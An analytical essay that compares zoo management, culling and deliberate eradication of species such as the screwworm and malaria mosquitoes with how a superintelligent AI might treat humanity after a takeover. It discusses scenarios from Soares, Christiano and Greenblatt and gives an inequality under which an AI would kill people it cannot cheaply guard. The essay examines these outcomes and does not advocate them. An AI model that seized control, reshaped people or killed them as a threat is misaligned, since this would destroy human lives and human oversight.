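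Zoos could not shelter every threatened species. In 2011, Dalia Conde and colleagues reported in *Science* that zoos held about one in seven threatened species of land vertebrate. Zoos keep a much larger share of threatened mammals than of threatened amphibians. Jeff Dawson and colleagues put the amphibian share at about 6% in 2014. Visitors come to see big animals, and zoos depend partly on ticket sales. Amphibians can also be hard to keep, as the toad's first four years in America showed. Space doesn't explain the difference, since thousands of toads fit in a few rooms.

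### What generations in captivity do

A captive population starts with only the genes its founders happened to carry. If *N* unrelated founders all breed equally, the share of the wild population's genetic diversity that survives the first step is on average

1 − 1/(2*N*)

Diversity here means the chance that two randomly picked copies of a gene differ. The black-footed ferret, a North American predator, probably had seven founders, according to vonHoldt, James and colleagues (2026) in *Evolving conservation*. By the formula, seven founders should keep about 93% of the wild population's diversity, but rare variants are easily lost. Seven animals carry 14 copies of each gene, so a variant that made up 5% of the copies in the wild has about a 49% chance (0.95¹⁴) of being missing. A population that stays small also keeps losing diversity every generation.

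The toads had an easier start, because if all 72 survivors at the population's low point had bred equally, they would have kept more than 99% of the remaining genetic diversity.

Zoos slow the losses by choosing which animals breed. They keep a family tree for the whole population and calculate each animal's mean kinship, which is how closely related it is on average to the rest. Animals with few relatives get priority. Ferret breeders have also produced about 140 young by artificial insemination, some from sperm frozen 10 to 20 years earlier.

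Captivity also changes which animals do well. Hitoshi Araki and colleagues (2007) found that each generation steelhead trout spent in Oregon hatcheries reduced their breeding success in the wild by about 40%. Elsbeth McPhee (2004) compared oldfield mice whose ancestors had spent between 0 and 35 generations in captivity. The longer the line had been captive, the less likely a mouse was to take cover when it saw a predator.

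Nobody intended these changes. Animals that would have died in the wild survive in a hatchery or laboratory, and the next generation inherits the traits that helped its parents thrive there. People living under an AI's care for many generations might change in the same way, even if the AI wanted to keep them as they were.

### Surplus animals

A safe, well-fed population keeps growing, but a zoo's space is fixed. The zoo can separate the sexes, use contraception, send animals elsewhere or kill some. American zoos mostly prefer contraception. Many European zoos are more willing to let animals breed and then kill the surplus, arguing that raising young is part of a natural life and that long use of contraceptives can leave a female infertile. In 2014 the director of the European zoo association estimated that its members killed 3,000 to 5,000 healthy animals a year to manage their populations.

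On 29 July 2025, Nuremberg Zoo shot 12 healthy Guinea baboons. The baboon house it opened in 2009 was meant for 25 adults and their young, but the troop had grown to more than 40. The zoo said that crowding had led to more fights, that contraception had not worked, and that it could not find suitable new homes for the animals. It had announced the plan well over a year earlier. Staff did not shoot pregnant females or animals in research studies. They took samples from the bodies and fed the remains to the zoo's predators.

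The zoo's director, Dag Encke, defended the killing as a legitimate last resort for preserving the population. Guinea baboons are declining in West Africa, and a troop that stopped breeding would grow old and die out. Animal welfare groups filed criminal complaints, arguing that the zoo had caused the overcrowding by breeding baboons it had no room for.

Encke's argument makes sense if the goal is to protect the population. It would sound monstrous if applied to a crowded town. Most people think each human life matters separately, and nobody may kill a dozen people to keep a community at a healthy size. Few zoos apply that rule to baboons, although many keepers are fond of individual animals.

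Nuremberg lacked space. A superintelligence could build more for a negligible share of its resources, though it might choose not to. The ferret programme has bred more than 11,000 young since 1987, but only about 650 ferrets are alive today, which is enough to continue the species. If an AI wanted humanity to continue but didn't particularly care how many people there were, it would need some way to hold the number steady, and the obvious way would be to control births.

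### What form an AI's care might take

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would keep people at all. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, they imagine an AI that values its own history and so might preserve human brains, or just a file recording how their atoms were arranged. The most likely way they see for people to go on living is for distant aliens to buy a copy of that file and run the people in it for their own purposes. They don't call this "alien zoo" a happy ending, and they say the people in it could argue about whether everyone had really died.

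Shelters and uploads, which take fewer resources than some other ways of keeping people alive on Greenblatt's list, are somewhat like the toads' captivity. A shelter would hold people as a tank holds toads, and an upload that nobody is running is like a seed in a seed bank. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes treated the survival of a tiny remnant of humanity in "zoo-like conditions" as roughly equivalent to extinction, and gave the two outcomes a combined chance of 29%.

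In his 2023 exchange with Christiano, Soares argued that even an AI that cared about what weak beings want could ruin them. It might grant everyone's wishes, and only very careful people would end up alive and well. It might have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. An AI could understand all these possibilities perfectly and still choose a way of helping that people would hate.

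Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said that for $5 he might give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the money could instead help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien species would likewise teach the aliens human values instead of giving them what they asked for.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, went further and suggested that an AI which cared about something human-like would prefer an idealised version to the humans who already exist. He speculated that a language model's ideal might be a mind even better than people are at producing internet text. He also expected the idea of caring about existing beings to change beyond recognition as an agent grew wiser. People once thought they owed a great deal to the gods of the sky and the harvest, and their descendants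 dropped those duties without feeling cruel because the gods no longer seemed real. Habryka thought he might himself come to see no reason to favour the beings who happen to be alive today.

Christiano found this a strange picture of helping. He said that ordinary people try something else when they discover that a creature dislikes their help, though some utilitarians may be an exception. He asked Soares to imagine humans meeting a weaker species that could talk and had preferences about as coherent as their own. The humans could avoid doing something the creatures considered as bad as murder by asking them and respecting the answer, even without a complete theory of what was good for them. He agreed that an AI willing to use only a trillionth of its resources might store people's minds and let their bodies die, but he didn't think anyone had to die if it used a billionth.

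Soares answered that he worried less about help people would refuse than about people agreeing to each step and ending up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, much as a teenager with unlimited power might commit for life to a foolish philosophy. Another participant replied that a helper with this worry could leave the weaker beings alone. By the end, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than before that an AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

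### Keeping a kind and keeping its members

Zoos are some evidence for Soares's view. The people who run them often care a great deal about a species, and they still decide which members may breed, where they live and sometimes when they die. A commenter in the same exchange pointed out that humans do a lot to protect endangered species but almost nothing to give the individual animals what they want. Keepers do study what toads need, but they judge the results mainly by survival and births, which are what the species needs. All the toads taken from the gorge in 2000 had died years before the first release, and their deaths did not make the project any less successful.

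Conservation offers weaker support for Habryka's idealised substitute, because conservationists usually want the original. Ferret breeders use old sperm to recover lost diversity, and bison managers regard cattle genes as contamination. Farming is a better precedent. Over thousands of years, people bred the aurochs, a large wild ox, into smaller, tamer cattle that gave more milk. The last aurochs died in Poland in 1627, and there are now more than a billion cattle. In these cases, people replaced animals when they wanted something from them and tried to keep them unchanged when they valued them as they were, and an AI could have either attitude to humans.

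Even a faithful attempt to preserve humanity as it is could save very little of what people value. By the founder formula, a thousand unrelated people would carry 99.95% of human genetic diversity, but they would leave behind most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages and nearly everyone people love.

Christiano's strongest point is that an AI could ask people what they want, and would probably understand the answer better than any keeper understands a toad. It therefore couldn't use ignorance as an excuse, as a keeper can. The toad and baboon cases can't test this point, because no zoo animal can explain what it wants.

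In September 1906 the Bronx Zoo, which later took in the spray toads, displayed a Congolese man named Ota Benga in its monkey house under its director William Hornaday, the bison campaigner. Unlike the toads, Benga could speak, and he fought back when crowds followed him around the grounds. The display ended within weeks, after Black ministers in New York protested publicly. Hornaday could have asked Benga at any time what he wanted, but he gave way when people he could not ignore objected.

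## Screwworms, malaria mosquitoes and deliberate extinction

A zoo that shoots its surplus baboons still wants baboons to exist, but there are a few other species that people want gone altogether. Sparing those species would take almost no resources, but that doesn't protect them, because *w*, the value that the more powerful agent puts on their survival, is negative. They survive only if they are hard to wipe out or enough people object to doing it.

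### How sterile flies removed the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, mostly livestock and wildlife but sometimes people. The larvae burrow into living flesh and eat it, and the resulting infections can kill. The pain is so bad that human patients get morphine before surgeons cut the larvae out, according to Freethink's *CRISPR could eradicate horrific parasite that’s killing cattle*.

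North America got rid of the screwworm fly by releasing sterilised flies, a method Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*. Factories rear huge numbers of screwworms and expose the pupae to just enough radiation to sterilise them without disabling them. Planes then release the adults, and a wild female that mates with a sterile male has no offspring.

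In an invented example, a region has a million wild males and a million wild females, and the population would normally grow fivefold each generation. Planes release nine million sterile males per generation.

| Generation | Wild females | Share of matings that are fertile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 5.3% |
| 3 | about 132,000 | 1.4% |
| 4 | about 9,500 | 0.1% |
| 5 | about 50 | 0.0006% |
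| 6 | none | |

Releasing sterile males works better as wild flies get rarer, which makes it unusually good at eliminating a population. With hunting and poisoning, the last few animals are usually the hardest to kill.

According to Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, the United States was free of the screwworm fly by 1966 and then worked with other countries to push it south through Mexico and Central America. In Upworthy Science's *When Are We Obligated To Edit Wild Creatures?*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt suggests the campaign may have been one of the greatest triumphs of animal well-being and says it had no obvious ecological effects. But the fly still lives across most of South America, where releasing enough sterile flies to eradicate it would probably cost too much.

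### The return

In 2023 Panama and Costa Rica detected a new screwworm outbreak, which spread through every country in Central America and into Mexico. By October 2026 those countries had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people.

The American agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, says she warned President Trump in the spring of 2025 that the country needed 500 million sterile flies a week and had only 100 million, all from a factory in Panama. She got $1.3 billion in emergency funding, but *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that production had not increased by the following June. Rollins blamed the previous administration for neglecting the problem, while Democrats blamed cuts to her department's staff.

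The government confirmed the first American case of the outbreak, in a calf in south Texas, on 3 June 2026. Kite (2026) reports in *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations* that there were 128 cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by 12 November. Officials have been trapping flies, inspecting animals and restricting livestock movement. At the end of November the fly was still spreading, and Davies (2026) reports in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* that a shortage of sterile flies was hampering the response.

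The emergency funding to fight the screwworm, a single species of fly, slightly exceeds the roughly $1.2 billion that the federal government reported spending on all protected species in 2020. This isn't surprising, since ranchers stand to lose a lot of money, but it shows that people will spend far more to eliminate a species that harms them than to conserve most harmless ones.

### Gene drives and the mosquito projects

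A gene normally has a 50% chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring. A gene drive raises that chance, in some designs to nearly 100%, so a trait can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers could use a gene drive to make a population collapse, for example by spreading a gene that leaves too few females. They could also use one to change the animals without killing them.

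Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young African children. Target Malaria, a research consortium funded largely by the Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving, wants to reduce the numbers of four of the world's more than 3,500 mosquito species. Its *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026) says that nobody has released gene drive mosquitoes in the wild, and the consortium hopes to begin field trials by 2030.

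In July 2025 the consortium got permission from Burkina Faso's biosafety and environment agencies to release modified mosquitoes without a gene drive, and nearby villages agreed. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 males altered to father almost only sons (Kupferschmidt 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). A week later the authorities ordered the team to stop and sealed its facilities, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project nationwide. APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that the ministry also said it would destroy the remaining samples. A local coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release.

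Other projects have continued. In Tanzania, scientists have engineered mosquitoes that hinder the development of malaria parasites, but so far only in containment. Target Malaria still works in Uganda with strains that have no gene drive, but Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads Africa needs data on gene edited mosquitos* says the project has no releases planned. South Africa is preparing to use sterile males against a mosquito that bites outdoors, where indoor spraying doesn't reach it, according to Wits University's *The future of malaria control is … more mosquitoes?* (2026). Uruguay is developing a gene drive against the screwworm.

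### When extinction might be justified

Kaebnick and colleagues, a group of 19 ethicists, conservationists and scientists, met in 2024 to discuss whether people should ever use genetic technology to wipe out a species. They considered three cases and reached a different answer for each.

Most of them found the case for eradicating the screwworm compelling. It causes terrible suffering, nobody seems to value it, and its disappearance from North and Central America had no known substantial effect on the environment. They thought the case was arguably even stronger for the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*, because malaria kills so many people. But they noted that ending malaria only requires eliminating the parasite, which people might manage with bed nets, vaccines, better health care and perhaps mosquitoes that can't carry it. For house mice and two kinds of rat, which threaten seabirds on islands,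 they supported local elimination only if the risk of losing the whole species was negligible.

Overall, they concluded that deliberate full extinction might be acceptable, "but only extremely rarely". Texas A&M University's *Study finds ethical justification to eradicate certain harmful species* (2025) lists the conditions they suggest:

- The species causes extreme suffering and death that people can't prevent in another way.
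- It threatens other species, isn't ecologically vital itself, and would leave no serious environmental damage behind.
- Genetic methods would work better than existing ones.
- The risk of unintended consequences is negligible.
- The species is a major threat to public health or food supplies.
- The harm outweighs the species' value, including any value it has in itself.
- Local communities and others affected take part in the decision.

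The paper treats these as considerations to weigh, and says that no simple set of criteria could settle every case.

Some people think this is too cautious. Esvelt argues that people may be morally obliged to remove a species from the wild if it causes immense suffering. In *Weapons of Mosquito Destruction*, Pueyo (2026) wants to eradicate a few mosquito species and sees no good reason for the delay. If a gene drive would work, each year of waiting could lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths.

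Others would not go as far as Kaebnick's group. Oregon State University's *Global eradication of ‘fly of death’ not ethically justified* describes an analysis that rejected worldwide eradication of the tsetse fly, which spreads sleeping sickness. The Prindle Institute (2026) warns that people are bad at predicting ecological effects, but accepts that the risk is greater with mosquitoes, which feed many other animals and pollinate some plants, than with a specialised parasite. Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* notes that nobody can recall a gene drive after releasing it or be sure of stopping it at a border.

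Keeping some of the animals would make the decision less final. Kaebnick's group defines full extinction as eradication everywhere outside "ex situ holding facilities", so a captive stock could remain. The Red List would call such a species extinct in the wild. The Panama factory already breeds about 100 million screwworms a week to destroy the wild ones, and scientists have learned to freeze screwworm embryos. Smallpox is a precedent, since one American and one Russian laboratory still hold the virus decades after its eradication. An AI that wanted people gone might likewise keep a few, or a file describing them, so that it could reverse its decision.

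### Keeping people but changing them

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares name the screwworm as one of the parasites that people might alter, perhaps to lay their eggs in plants. An AI that preserved humanity might similarly breed humans without music or loneliness, if it found those abhorrent. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares said he thought an AI was moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans. But he expected it to alter them until they were only a facsimile, which he did not count as sparing us.

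The mosquito projects partly support this argument. The Tanzanian scientists want to keep the mosquito and remove a trait they object to, and Kaebnick's group prefers that to extinction. This change is the purpose of the project, unlike the accidental changes that captivity causes.

But the trait they want to remove kills people. The mosquito would otherwise stay much the same and could still bite. No comparable project aims to change the jewel wasp, another parasite that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, whose larvae eat cockroaches alive. Plenty of people find its habits revolting, but it does them no harm. So far people have mostly used genetic technology on wild animals to prevent harm, and have not tried to make nature suit their tastes.

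This may only be because the technology is new and expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares are describing what people would do at the limits of technology, and some people already want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. People have also reshaped dogs and cattle to suit themselves for thousands of years. The record therefore can't rule out an AI that edits people for its own satisfaction, but it suggests that an AI would first remove whatever makes us dangerous to it, which is more likely to be our ability to build another AI than our music.

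### Humans as a threat

Soares thinks this ability would give even an indifferent AI a reason to kill people instead of policing them, especially since people would try to evade monitoring.

The risk adds two terms to the inequality. Let *m* be the share of its resources that the AI spends on guarding people, and *r* the chance that they bring it down anyway and it loses everything. It then spares them when

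*w* > *c* + *m* + *r*

Christiano thought *m* could be well below a trillionth and *r* well below a billionth. Another commenter calculated that giving every person several superintelligent guards would take little energy compared with what people's own bodies use. On these figures, an AI that valued human survival at a millionth of its resources would easily tolerate the danger. But if *r* were one in 100,000, the same AI would be better off killing everyone, even though it cared about people as much as Christiano thinks people care about weaker beings.

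The history of malaria supports Christiano's view here. The United States, Europe and China all eliminated the disease without exterminating the mosquitoes that carried it. They killed many mosquitoes with insecticide, but had no need to kill the rest once the parasite was under control. Interest in gene drives is greatest in Africa, where existing methods are becoming less effective and money is short. Worldwide, malaria programmes had $3.9 billion in 2024 against a target of $9.3 billion. People tend to consider extermination when they lack the resources to control a threat, and a superintelligence could have ample resources for control.

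The screwworm case supports Soares's argument. For decades governments kept the fly out of North America without eradicating it in the south, but it has since returned. Kaebnick and colleagues take its return as a sign that only complete eradication might be permanent. An AI might be far more reliable at containment than a government department, but it would also have much more to lose from a single lapse.

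The danger to people would be greatest early on. An AI that had just seized power might not have total control, so *r* could be large and guarding people could be hard. Greenblatt attributes deaths from this cause to the takeover, not to the AI wanting people dead for its own sake.

### How rare hostility is

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that if AIs take over, there is about an 8% chance that they kill many people because they actively want to, and a 4% chance that they kill everyone for that reason. These figures include changing people without their consent so drastically that it amounts to killing them. Training might give an AI strange preferences about humans, but he expects that an AI that reflected on them would probably end up with preferences less specifically about what happens to the people alive now.

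Scientists have named roughly two million species. If people were seriously trying to wipe out 20 of them, that would be one in 100,000, and the real list may be shorter. Most of the targets do enormous harm, and even the malaria mosquito has defenders. Taken alone, this rate suggests that even 4% is too high, but it is probably too low for us, because an AI would have much more to do with humans than people have to do with most beetles.

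People haven't always been so restrained. Between 1888 and 1909 the Tasmanian government paid more than 2,000 bounties for thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers accused of killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. Marie Attard and colleagues later modelled the thylacine's skull and concluded that its jaws were probably too weak to hunt adult sheep. The farmers had decided how much harm the animal did, and nobody had to check their claim before the government paid the bounties.

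In all these cases, people killed animals because the animals harmed, or seemed to harm, humans and livestock. Hardly anyone wants to exterminate a harmless species out of pure dislike. This fits Greenblatt's view that active hostility is unlikely, though we can't infer from it whether the right figure is 4% or a tenth of that. The cases are less reassuring about the deaths he counts under takeover, because people have often killed animals they saw as a threat.

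Kaebnick's group wants the people affected to have a say, and local communities to have the most influence over local eliminations. The flies have no say, and humans judge both the harm the flies do and the value of their lives. The group admits that a dislike of parasites might be influencing that judgment. It notes that conservationists have even eradicated parasites, such as the condor louse, from the endangered animals they were trying to save.

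An AI could apply the same conditions to us. Humans slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, often after short and miserable lives, and threaten many other species. By those measures we do far more harm than the screwworm. We would have to rely on the condition that spared the mosquito, which allows extinction only if there is no other way to prevent the harm, and point out that a superintelligence could close the slaughterhouses without killing anyone.
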